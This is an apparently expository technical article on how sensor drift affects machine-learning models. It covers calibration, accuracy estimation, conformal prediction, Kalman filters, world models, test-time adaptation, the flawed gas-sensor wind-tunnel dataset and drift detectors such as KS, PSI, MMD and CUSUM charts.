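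Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew, with every method tested. Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate a network, divides its scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. It worked well on undistorted images, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose considerably under stronger distortion. In a test on advertising data, where some category values were replaced with random ones, it gave a worse Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) than no recalibration. Ensembles of ten networks generally did best, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

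The results show that good calibration before deployment does not guarantee good calibration afterwards. They are less informative about slow sensor drift, because heavily blurred images look unlike the training images, which is when ensembles have an advantage.

Later work has tried to repair calibration for particular kinds of shift. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports lower calibration error on simulated covariate shift. In the worked example, a method that assumed covariate shift would make no correction. Under that assumption, σ(2x) would still be the right risk for a reading x, so the model would be perfectly calibrated.

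### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Monitoring teams often have to wait months for outcomes, so researchers have developed ways to estimate accuracy from predictions alone. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as the estimate, which is correct if the probabilities are well calibrated. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, refined the idea with average thresholded confidence. They use labelled data from before deployment to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy. They then estimate accuracy in deployment as the share of new predictions above the same threshold. Their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and text datasets.

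In the worked example, estimated accuracy is the share of predictions with confidence above a threshold of about 64 per cent. After the sensor drifts, this estimate rises from 77.8 to 80.3 per cent, while true accuracy falls to 73.3 per cent. If the quantity the sensor measures had risen instead, the estimate would have been off by less than a percentage point.

Garg and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is unavoidable without a further assumption that fixes the new relation between input and outcome. Without one, nobody can identify an arbitrary classifier's accuracy, even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution and the new inputs. Their proof compares two kinds of shift that produce the same inputs but different error rates, so an estimator that is right about one must be wrong about the other. The last two rows of the table are another such pair.

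*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) states that a related method assumes calibrated probabilities and no concept drift. If there is concept drift, the method may underestimate the change in performance. A drifting sensor normally violates both assumptions.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test, using a model that predicted which users of a music streaming service would cancel their subscriptions. In one scenario, users became less active. In another, their behaviour stayed the same, but a simulated database fault set the recorded activity of a random half of them to zero. The fault is cruder than sensor drift, but both change the recorded data without a change in what is being measured.

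The table compares two ways to estimate the model's F1 score without new outcomes. Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new inputs, which assumes that the chance of cancelling for a given record has not changed. Optimal transport moves the old inputs towards the new ones and keeps the old outcomes, which assumes that only the way inputs are recorded has changed. For each method, the table gives the average error over 30 runs, alongside the error from assuming that the score had not changed.

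| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting worked extremely well when behaviour changed, but was worse than doing nothing when the recording failed. When both happened at once, neither method did better than assuming no change. An engineer would therefore need to know what caused the shift before choosing an estimator.

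Confidence can still be useful when the instrument changes in a more visible way. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) studied natural and medical images acquired in different ways. Raw confidence tends to be too high, and recalibrating all classes together can leave rare ones badly estimated, so they calibrated each class separately and combined several confidence scores. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, they report a relative reduction of 43 per cent in estimation error compared with the best existing methods in real-world classification. Their calibration step still uses only labelled data from before the shift.

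*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises existing estimators for relying only on evidence from the model being evaluated, and adds a large general-purpose model as a second source of evidence. That may help with unfamiliar images, but if the input is a single temperature reading, both models would receive the same wrong number.

### Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

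Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set or interval that should contain the true outcome at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. In the basic version, an engineer sets aside n labelled cases and records how far each prediction is from the outcome. The engineer then sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. The interval for each new prediction extends by that error on either side.

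The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, because a poor model gets wide intervals. But it requires the new case and the set-aside cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that drift over time breaks this condition and voids the guarantee.

If prediction errors are normally distributed, a 90 per cent prediction interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the prediction. Sensor drift that shifts every prediction by one standard deviation of the error reduces coverage to 74 per cent, and a shift of two reduces it to 36 per cent. The interval's width stays the same, so it does not reveal the drift.

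Weighted conformal prediction is meant to restore the guarantee by giving more weight to set-aside cases that resemble the new inputs. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains that this works for covariate shift if the weights are right. But a drifting sensor usually causes concept drift, which weights based on inputs alone cannot correct.

Choi tested several versions on air-quality data from an Italian city, where five metal-oxide sensors stood at road level beside a certified reference analyser. *Variational Autoencoder for Calibration* (2025) describes this set-up and notes evidence of both sensor drift and concept drift. Choi used 7,344 hourly observations over 347 days to predict the analyser's carbon monoxide readings from the cheap sensors and the weather. The prediction intervals were meant to cover 90 per cent of those readings.

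One version uses covariate weights. Another assumes that the sensors still respond the same way to a given concentration and type of weather, and infers from the new readings how pollution has changed. A third, included for comparison, recalibrates the intervals with outcomes from the new period.

| Method | Weekdays to weekends | Spring to autumn 2004 | Spring 2004 to spring 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
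| Standard | 86.7% | 75.1% | 43.7% |
| Covariate weights | 88.7% | 73.3% | 45.1% |
| Stable sensor response | 89.4% | 70.8% | 49.1% |
| Recalibrated with new outcomes | 89.2% | 89.9% | 88.6% |

After a year, intervals meant to contain 90 per cent of outcomes contained fewer than half, and neither of the adjustments that use no new outcomes came close to correcting them. From spring to autumn, both adjustments made coverage worse. The method that assumes a stable sensor response reached 90.1 per cent coverage in a separate test, where Choi constructed the shift to keep that response stable. But engineers can't check this assumption by looking at the inputs.

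The year-over-year comparison involves similar seasons, which makes ageing sensors a plausible cause, but the test doesn't rule out others. Choi also lists changes in weather within the study's four broad weather categories, a poorly fitting model, dependence between successive hours and limited overlap between the two periods.

Prediction sets can keep high coverage despite sensor drift. In *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, Choi (2026) used batches 1 to 7 of the ten batches of gas measurements as the labelled source, and fitted weights that also allow the relation between readings and gases to change. Coverage was 91.1 per cent in batch 9 and 91.3 per cent in batch 10. When Choi also used the fitted shift to adjust the model's predictions, the prediction sets became smaller, but coverage fell to 74.0 and 83.0 per cent. How to decide, without new outcomes, when to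 make this adjustment is still an open problem.

### What adaptive methods recover when outcomes arrive

If true outcomes keep arriving, the system can correct its intervals as it goes. Gibbs and Candès introduced the standard method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It starts with a target miss rate α, such as 0.1, and a working value α_t that sets the width of the next interval. After each outcome, it applies the update

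α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which widens the next interval. Each success raises it by 0.001, which narrows the interval slightly.

Adding up the updates over T steps gives

average miss rate − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT)

Gibbs and Candès prove that α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows, however the sensor or the world changes. For γ = 0.01, this guarantees that the average miss rate is within about 10 percentage points of the target after 1,000 outcomes and about 1 point after 10,000.

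This guarantee covers only the long-run average, so misses can still cluster in a bad month or among one group of patients. The method achieves it partly by allowing extreme intervals, since an α_t below zero produces an interval that contains every possible value. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a later version that adapts to the size of the shift and adds bounds on coverage over shorter periods.

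Adaptive intervals also leave the prediction biased. If drift moves every prediction by one standard deviation of the error, a symmetrical interval has to extend about 2.28 standard deviations either way to regain 90 per cent coverage, which makes it 39 per cent wider than one centred on a corrected prediction. The difference was much larger in Choi's year-over-year comparison, where the recalibrated intervals had an average width of 1.29 on the logarithmic scale, against 0.37 for the standard ones. The upper end of a typical recalibrated interval was therefore about 3.6 times the lower end, instead of 1.4 times.

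Updating the predictions as well as the intervals can make the intervals narrower. In simulations with a 90 per cent coverage target, *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) compared standard adaptive methods with one that also adjusts past predictions. In one setting, the retrospective method had 90.5 per cent coverage and an average interval width of 2.9, while the others had 91 to 96 per cent coverage and average widths of 3.9 to 6.3. The distribution changed abruptly in that test, so the results do not show how much retrospective adjustment would help with slow drift.

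All of these corrections depend on outcomes that are timely and independent of the drifting sensor. If fever outcomes take a month to arrive, the intervals lag a month behind the thermometer's drift. Outcomes measured with the drifting thermometer would hide the error, as they do in retraining.

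## What happens when the model keeps updating on drifting data?

A frozen model gives engineers a stable reference for checking drifted readings, because its parameters still reflect the original data. If a model keeps updating on its readings and the drift is slow enough, its predictions shift with the readings, and the drifted readings look normal.

### A filter that follows its sensor

A Kalman filter is a simple example of an updating system. It keeps a running estimate of a quantity. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes a cycle in which a motion model predicts the state and its uncertainty, and each new measurement then corrects both.

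Suppose the filter tracks a single quantity and predicts that it will stay where it is. The predicted reading is then the current estimate, m. The innovation ν is the difference between the new reading and the predicted one:

νₜ = xₜ − mₜ₋₁

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + Kνₜ

The filter gain K, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards each reading. It is unrelated to the sensor's gain.

Now let the true quantity stay constant while the sensor drifts upwards by c per step. On average, each step raises the reading by c and the estimate by K times the innovation. The mean innovation d therefore changes according to

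dₜ₊₁ = dₜ + c − Kdₜ

and settles where Kd = c, which gives d = c/K. From then on the estimate rises by c per step, exactly as fast as the sensor's error.

With c = 0.01 and K = 0.2, the mean innovation settles near 0.05 within about 20 steps. After 1,000 steps the sensor reads 10 units too high and the estimate is 9.96 units too high. If the random part of the innovation has a standard deviation of 1, the mean is a twentieth of that. An engineer who averaged the innovations would need about 3,600 of them before the expected average was three standard errors above zero. By then the sensor would be off by 36 units.

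If the sensor were accurate and the true quantity rose by 0.01 per step, the mean innovation would also be 0.05, but the estimate would be only 0.04 below the true value.

A smaller K makes the drift easier to see. With K = 0.02, the mean innovation is 0.5, but the estimate also lags 0.49 behind any real change of the same speed. Engineers who compare new inputs with a rolling reference face the same trade-off. A sudden offset leaves even less lasting evidence than a steady drift. When K = 0.2, each innovation after the offset is 20 per cent smaller than the last, so only about a tenth of the original innovation remains after ten steps.

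This filter is especially vulnerable because its model has no information about the usual level of the quantity. If the quantity instead tends to return to a known average, and each prediction moves a tenth of the way back towards it, then with K = 0.2 a constant sensor offset leaves a lasting innovation of 36 per cent of the offset. The estimate still absorbs 71 per cent of the offset, but the evidence of a problem no longer fades.

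### The filter's reported uncertainty

The filter also reports a variance P for its estimate. At each step it computes

P⁻ = P + Q

K = P⁻/(P⁻ + R)

P = (1 − K)P⁻

where Q is the variance of the quantity's own random movement, R is the variance of the sensor noise, and P⁻ is the variance before the reading arrives. The readings do not appear in these equations, so an engineer could calculate every reported variance before switching the sensor on.

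If Q is 0.04 and R is 0.8, K settles at 0.2, the innovations have a standard deviation of 1, and the filter reports a standard deviation of 0.4 for its estimate. After 1,000 steps of drift, it still reports 0.4, although the estimate is off by 25 times that amount. *Physical AI* notes that a Kalman filter's uncertainty estimates depend on the accuracy of its model and generally grow when something blocks the view. Wrong readings do not increase the reported uncertainty the way missing ones do.

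Some filters adjust Q or R when the innovations become larger than expected. That would hardly help here, because the drift raises the average squared innovation only from 1 to 1.0025.

Adding a second sensor reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If the filter assigns both sensors the same noise variance, it moves its estimate towards the average of the two readings, so when one sensor is off by b, the estimate ends up off by b/2. The faulty sensor's innovation then settles at +b/2 and the sound sensor's at −b/2. These cancel in the update, so the estimate stays where it is. The filter gives more weight to the sensor with less noise, so if the drifting sensor has a quarter of the other's noise variance, 80 per cent of its error passes into the estimate.

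Engineers can see a growing disagreement between two sensors, but they can't tell from it which sensor has drifted. They can also make the filter estimate the bias as part of the state, as *Learning to Bias* (2026) does in a simulated tracking problem.

An error in the state estimate can become a physical error when a machine acts on it. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) describes a humanoid robot whose controller learned to dance in a simulation where the position estimate had random noise but no lasting error. On the real robot, the estimate drifted and had persistent offsets. The controller followed this estimate, so the robot drifted sideways, and it fell during a dance with long stretches on one leg.

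The developers then trained a version with drifting position estimates so the controller would rely less on absolute position. Later versions started from that one but were trained without the drifting estimates, and in simulation they went back to following absolute position. The hardware evidence for the change therefore comes from comparing only two versions of the controller.

### Learned world models

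An engineer who builds a Kalman filter has to specify how the measured quantity changes and how the sensor responds to it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) contrasts this with a learned world model, which learns both from recorded observations and actions. Such a model is a network that keeps a latent state, an internal summary of the situation, and predicts what it will observe next.

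Dreamer is a widely studied family of these models. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) sets out its structure. A recurrent state h summarises the past, and the network updates it from its previous value, the previous latent state s and the last action a:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The network then makes two estimates of the current latent state. One uses only hₜ, and the other also uses the new observation xₜ. The difference between them has the same role as the innovation in a Kalman filter. Training brings the two estimates closer together. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), this lets the model generate realistic sequences without any observations.

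These models have no fixed K, so the c/K formula does not apply. How far a reading moves the latent state depends on the network's weights and the situation. The effect of a biased observation can still persist, because each state feeds into the next prediction. Dreamer is also trained to keep enough detail in the latent state to reconstruct the observation. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) notes that this encourages the model to retain irrelevant detail from corrupted images. TD-MPC2, a world model without a reconstruction step, is not trained to retain that detail, but its encoder still processes the corrupted pixels.

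Very few experiments test learned world models on slowly biased observations. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark, tests four Dreamer-type agents on perturbations designed by an adversary. These are a poor guide to ageing sensors, because an adversary looks for the most harmful change, whereas ageing has physical causes.

The closest test is a simulation in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (Nuchkrua and Boonto, 2026). The simulated system had two state variables, one of which had to follow a repeating wave. From step 300, the physical system stayed the same, but the sensors' gains rose smoothly towards 1.35 and 1.25, and each sensor began to pick up some of the other variable.

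A controller with a fixed model kept relying on the biased state estimate and had a lasting tracking error. A more cautious controller stayed within the safety limits but could not correct the bias either. Nuchkrua and Boonto's method restored tracking. It measures surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the new observation, and updates the model in small steps to make such observations more probable.

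The test shows that updating can help, but not how well it would work for an ageing sensor, because about 95 per cent of the drift took place within 240 steps, faster than most sensors age. In a linear system, readings from drifted sensors can also look almost the same as readings from sound sensors attached to a system whose dynamics have changed. The simulated system was nearly linear, and the method could update its model of either the sensors or the dynamics. Low surprise therefore doesn't establish that the update corrected the right part of the model.

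An experiment with faulty actuators shows more clearly why prediction errors are a weak signal. In *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) took frozen world models that planned a robot's movements from camera images, then rotated or rescaled the robot's commands. The obvious warning signal is residual energy, the squared prediction error summed over all latent dimensions. For the weakest shifts, it had an AUC of 0.44 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

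Part of the reason is that a small shift contributes only its square to the total, which already contains the model's ordinary errors in every dimension. The energy can even fall when the actuator is faulty. For instance, if its gain drops, the robot moves less and its movements are easier to predict.

Li and colleagues calculated how each kind of actuator fault would change the predictions and looked for errors only in those directions. Their score's AUC was up to 0.38 higher than that of residual energy. They also tested the method on a real arm with a 10-degree offset in its base joint, which the joint's own sensor did not detect. Using the wrist camera, the method estimated the offset at 10.1 degrees. Correcting for it reduced the median reach error from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm, about the same as the arm's ordinary variation.

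The method worked because the camera provided evidence independent of the joint sensor. But it assumes that the actuator is at fault, so it might misread a slipped camera as a slipped joint. Li and colleagues prove that, even with perfect cameras, data from one session cannot reveal a shift smaller than the normal variation between sessions, however many robots take part, unless engineers record a fault-free reference in the same session.

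### Where the labels for retraining come from

The effect of drift on a retrained model depends on where the new labels come from. In the example with a true risk of σ(2z), the sensor gains an offset of 0.5, so the right formula for a reading x becomes σ(2x − 1), but the deployed model still uses σ(2x). The table shows what happens if engineers refit the model on a large amount of drifted data.

| Labels used for refitting | Formula after refitting | Average confidence | Accuracy |
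|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen model) | σ(2x) | 79.6% | 73.3% |
| Independently observed outcomes | σ(2x − 1) | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| The model's own probabilities | σ(2x) | 79.6% | 73.3% |
| The model's own yes/no answers | approaches a step at x = 0 | approaches 100% | 73.3% |

A model updated on independent outcomes can absorb the offset completely. If it is updated on its own probabilities, it returns to the formula it started with, since no other formula fits them better. Updating on its own yes/no answers is worse. The model already reproduces those answers without error, so without regularisation the fit keeps getting steeper. Its confidence approaches 100 per cent, while its decisions and their accuracy stay the same.

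Labels derived from the drifting sensor have a similar effect. Suppose a hospital records a fever whenever the thermometer reads 38.0 °C or more, and the thermometer from the earlier example drifts until it reads 0.5 °C low. The recorded fever rate falls from about 14 to about 4 per cent, although 13 per cent of patients still have a fever. A model retrained on these records predicts fever too rarely, but it does well in validation because the validation labels contain the same error.

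Independent labels have drawbacks too. In the worked example, engineers would need about 660 outcomes to estimate the missing correction of 1 in the log-odds with a standard error of 0.1, even if they already knew the slope. The sensor may also keep drifting while they collect them. If a team refits every month on the previous two months of outcomes, the model's correction for drift is on average a month out of date at each refit and two months out of date just before the next one.

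Some methods try to make better use of a small number of labels. One is active learning, in which an algorithm selects the measurements most worth labelling. *Cross-Domain Active Learning for Electronic Nose Drift Compensation* applies it to the ten batches of gas data described earlier.

Training on a model's own labels can still help if most of those labels are right. Lin et al. used semi-supervised knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another's predictions, on the same ten batches. The method raised accuracy by up to 18 per cent relative to the baseline across 30 random divisions of the test data. Unlike a single temperature reading, drifted measurements of one gas may still form a cluster, and a second model can learn the cluster's shape from labels that are only mostly correct.

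### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation adjusts a deployed model using new inputs without labels. One of the simplest forms is per-batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the current batch and divides by its standard deviation:

x̂ = (x − batch mean)/(batch standard deviation)

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition*, apply this subtraction to a network's internal features to reduce the effect of gas-sensor drift. The subtraction removes a constant sensor offset but also removes a real change in the measured quantity.

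The next table uses the same worked example, with batches large enough to give reliable averages. The readings rise by half a standard deviation in both rows.

| What changed | Observed rate | Mean prediction, raw | Mean prediction, normalised | Accuracy, raw | Accuracy, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads 0.5 high | 50.0% | 64.8% | 50.0% | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| True values 0.5 higher | 64.8% | 64.8% | 50.0% | 79.6% | 74.9% |

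Normalisation fully restores the model's performance when the sensor has drifted, but when the true values have risen, it removes that rise from the inputs. The model then still predicts an average risk of 50 per cent while the actual rate is 64.8 per cent, and accuracy falls by nearly five points. The normalised inputs are the same in both rows and the same as before the change, so a monitor placed after the normalisation step would detect neither change.

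If every measurement in a batch comes from one gas, the batch mean contains that gas's signature, and subtracting the mean removes the information the classifier needs. Small batches also add noise, since the mean of 16 readings varies by a quarter of the standard deviation of a single reading.

Other methods change the network's parameters. TENT, for example, adjusts scale and shift parameters to make the network's predictions more confident. As in the retraining example, predictions can become more confident without becoming more accurate. A network can meet the objective by giving every input the same answer with near-certainty.

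*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes how errors can build up over long deployments until a model predicts only a few classes for all inputs, a failure known as model collapse. Developers can reset the model at regular intervals, but a full reset also discards useful adaptation, and a fixed schedule doesn't depend on how close the model is to collapse. Lim and colleagues instead use the model's behaviour to decide when to reset it and which parts to reset.

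Another common safeguard is a teacher, a second copy of the network that supplies training targets to the one being adapted. Its weights are usually a moving average of the adapted network's weights, so it picks up the same errors after a delay. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that this kind of teacher fails to stop errors accumulating over long sequences. A fixed teacher often prevented collapse but sometimes slowed adaptation.

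Continual updating does not always cause a model to collapse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) ran three methods, including TENT, without resets on a stream of 256 batches of distorted images. The stream cycled through six severe distortions, two of which appeared twice, 160 batches apart. None of the methods showed a sustained loss of accuracy. TENT's accuracy on images with added noise was 74.4 per cent the first time and 76.4 per cent the second. But 256 batches is short compared with months of operation, and switching between strong distortions is unlike slow, one-way drift.

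Adaptation can also change the wrong part of a system. In Li and colleagues' actuator experiment, five existing methods updated the robot's world model using its recent prediction errors. When the robot had to push an object to a target with a faulty actuator, the frozen model succeeded 65.0 per cent of the time. The best of the five methods raised this by 2.3 percentage points, while the other four did worse than the frozen model in this task and a second one. Estimating the fault and correcting the commands raised success to 86.2 per cent, close to the 87.3 per cent achieved without a fault. Li and colleagues suggest that the adaptation methods may have built the actuator's error into the world model.

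### The wind-tunnel recordings

A model can learn drift even from independent, correct labels if the outcomes and the drift both vary with the date. This happened with a set of wind-tunnel recordings, not part of the ten-batch dataset, that Vergara and colleagues published in 2013. They placed 72 metal-oxide sensors, in nine modules of eight, in the tunnel and recorded ten gases over 16 months. Each of the 18,000 recordings lasted 260 seconds, with the gas flowing from second 20 to second 200. The recordings became a standard test for gas-recognition algorithms.

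Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, found a flaw in the dataset. The recording times in the file names showed that the original laboratory had measured the gases in separate blocks, often weeks apart. The published description mentioned a random order, which readers could easily have assumed applied to the gases too.

The sensors' baseline (their output before any gas arrives) drifted over those months. A recording's baseline therefore indicated roughly when it was made, and the date indicated which gas was used. Both long-term and short-term drift were strongest in the modules near the centre of the airflow, where the gas was most concentrated, which suggests that exposure to the gases may have caused some of the drift.

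Dennler and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a random 80 per cent of the recordings from one module and tested it on the rest, using a tenth of a second of data at a time. From the first tenth of a second, recorded about 20 seconds before any gas entered the tunnel, the classifier named the gas correctly in 94.3 per cent of recordings, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. From second 40, when the gas had probably reached the sensors, accuracy was 100 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the later figure would have concluded that the classifier recognised gases extremely well.

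Next they subtracted each sensor's reading at the start of the recording, the usual correction for a drifting baseline. Accuracy fell to chance at the start, because every sensor then read zero. By second 5 it was clearly above chance again, 15 seconds before the gas entered. The baseline also moved a little within each recording, in a pattern that had changed over the months, and an offset correction can't remove that movement.

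To measure how much real gas recognition remained, Dennler and colleagues chose three gases that the laboratory had recorded close together in time. They left out the sensor that drifted most and used a module with less drift. Without the offset correction, accuracy was about 75 per cent before the gas entered and hardly improved afterwards. With the correction, it stayed near the chance level of 33 per cent until the gas entered, then rose to slightly above 60 per cent.

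That last figure is not a reliable estimate of accuracy on the whole dataset. The module was off to one side and probably received less gas, which would make recognition harder. But distinguishing three gases should be easier than distinguishing ten, so studies that used the full dataset very likely overestimated their accuracy. Dennler and colleagues listed 17 publications that might be affected, then 18 in the journal version (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022).

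A deployed system that retrains on recent data can make the same mistake. If a thermometer's offset grows through the autumn while influenza becomes more common, a model can learn to treat the offset as a sign of influenza, even if every diagnosis it trains on is correct. Testing on randomly chosen records would hide the problem, just as mixing the batches did with the ten-batch gas data.

Dennler and colleagues recommend measuring a reference gas at short intervals and presenting the gases in random order. Where that isn't practical, they suggest recording each gas in several separate blocks, so that researchers can train a model on some blocks and test it on others.

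### Re-examinations of published results

Chang, Byun and colleagues (2023) analysed the wind-tunnel data with deep-learning methods in *A Study of Drift Effect in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor*. They also found that they could identify gases before they were released, and concluded that the reported accuracies were too high.

The most contested re-examination is of a 2020 paper by Imam and Cleland, who built an odour-learning network modelled on the mammalian olfactory bulb. They trained it on one sample of each of the ten gases and tested it on copies of those samples with part of the data replaced by noise. Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker (2024) repeated the simulation in *Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit*. The network recognised toluene from samples taken 90 seconds into the recording, but it did equally well with samples taken at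 15 seconds, before the gas was released.

The original test replaced 60 per cent of a sample and left the other 40 per cent identical to the training data. When Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker trained and tested the network on separate recordings of the same gas, it failed to identify the gas in noisy samples. When they subtracted the baseline, it failed even without added noise. They also reported that a simple lookup table did as well as the network on the original task.

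In a published reply, Moyal, Imam and Cleland (2024) accepted the description of the dataset but disputed that it affected their findings. They said they had set out to restore patterns corrupted by noise, and that drift between recordings was irrelevant because each test sample came from the same recording as its training sample. They agreed that the network did not generalise to separate releases of a gas, but considered this unsurprising because turbulence exposes each sensor to a very different concentration every time.

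They also found a fault in the lookup table, which could not reject unfamiliar inputs. It classified all 100 random patterns it was given as known gases. When they replaced its similarity measure and added a rejection threshold, its accuracy on the original benchmark was 8.2 per cent.

The reply makes a good case that the network can restore a corrupted pattern, and it weakens the comparison with the lookup table. But the experiment still isn't evidence of odour recognition, because a network that performs equally well with no odour in the tunnel could be restoring a record of sensor drift.

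Researchers still use the recordings to test gas recognition. Chen and colleagues tested their normalisation method on them in 2025, splitting them randomly into training and test data, and do not cite the work on the recording order. Their best system identified known gases almost perfectly and rejected 99.6 per cent of samples from gases absent from training. But those unfamiliar gases also came from different recording sessions, so the system may have been detecting the change of session as well as the change of gas. Normalisation may have removed some of the differences between sessions, but given Dennler and colleagues' results with offset subtraction, it is unsafe to assume that it removed them all.

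## How do drift detectors work, and how soon do they see a slow change?

A drift detector compares recent data with earlier data and raises an alarm when the difference is larger than chance would normally produce. Most detectors use only the model's inputs. Some of these compare one batch of inputs with another, and others add up small deviations across a sequence of readings. Detectors that count the model's mistakes also need the true outcomes.

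In the ramp example, a sensor delivers 200 independent, normally distributed readings a day with standard deviation σ. Their mean rises by 0.01σ a day, so after 20 days it has moved by 0.2σ. Engineers compare the readings with a fixed reference, a stored sample of trusted inputs that they do not update, rather than with a rolling reference of recent inputs. The fixed reference is large enough that its sampling error is negligible.

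### Comparing two batches of inputs

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares cumulative distributions. F(x) is the share of new readings at or below a value x, and F_ref(x) is the same share in the reference. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = maxₓ |F(x) − F_ref(x)|

If nothing has changed and the reference is very large, a batch of n readings gives a gap above 1.36/√n about 5 per cent of the time. For 200 readings that limit is 0.096, and daily tests would give a false alarm about every 20 days. Raising the limit to 0.129 reduces this to about one a year. In the ramp example, the gap between the underlying distributions reaches 0.129 on day 32. Random variation tends to widen the measured gap, so the alarm will often come earlier.

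The KS test responds best to changes in the middle of a distribution, according to *Distribution Shift*, a page in the documentation for DataEval, a software library for checking datasets. For gradual sensor ageing, the page recommends the Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps at all values instead of taking only the largest gap. This recommendation is practical guidance, not an experimental result. The page also warns that the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, does not detect a change in spread if the median stays the same. The Mann–Whitney test would therefore miss a gain error in a sensor whose readings are centred on zero.

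Banks and other lenders often use the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides the reference into bins, usually ten of equal size, and compares the share of new readings in each bin, pᵢ, with the share in the reference, qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change and an index above 0.25 means a large one. The ramp contributes 0.1 to the index by day 32 and 0.25 by day 51. But chance adds about 0.045 for a batch of 200 readings and about 0.18 for a batch of 50, so a batch of 50 will usually exceed 0.1 even when nothing has changed.

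Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works with many features at once. It uses a kernel k(x, y), a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With x and x′ drawn from the new inputs and y and y′ from the reference,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If both sets come from the same distribution, inputs are as similar across the sets as within them, and the statistic's expected value is zero. To set the alarm threshold, the detector pools the two sets, splits them at random many times and recalculates the statistic for each split. It raises an alarm if the original value is larger than, say, 95 per cent of the recalculated values. The calculation compares every input with every other, so doubling the data roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

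A domain classifier is a second model that tells old inputs from new ones. Engineers train it on part of the data and test it on the rest. If it does reliably better than guessing, the distributions must differ. This works poorly for a small shift in a single feature. On day 20 of the ramp, even the best possible classifier would be right only 54 per cent of the time. With 200 held-out readings, the accuracy has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so this result would be hard to distinguish from chance. The method is more useful when the change is in the relationships among many features.

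Very large batches create the opposite problem, because differences too small to matter become statistically significant. One of DataEval's detectors monitors how well an autoencoder, a network that compresses inputs and rebuilds them, reconstructs new data. It treats every batch as having at most 75 samples, so the average reconstruction error has to rise by about 0.2 standard deviations to trigger an alarm, however large the batch is. This prevents alarms over trivial changes but gives up the main advantage of a large batch for detecting slow drift.

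### Adding up small deviations

A Shewhart chart is a simple tool from factory quality control. For the ramp example, it compares each day's mean with the reference mean and raises an alarm if they differ by more than three standard errors. The standard error of a day's mean is σ/√200, or 0.071σ. *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010) notes that such limits give false alarms 0.27 per cent of the time but are insensitive to small shifts. The chart tests each day separately, so a run of slightly high days does not add up to an alarm.

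The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart carries that evidence forward. Let yₜ be the difference between the mean on day t and the reference mean, in standard errors. Starting from C₀ = 0, the chart computes

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

and raises an alarm when Cₜ exceeds a limit h. A matching sum watches for falls. The allowance k is subtracted every day, so ordinary variation keeps pulling the sum back to zero. With k = 0.5, a day that is 1.2 standard errors high adds 0.7 to the sum. Eight such days in a row take it to 5.6, past a limit of 5, although none of them comes close to three standard errors.

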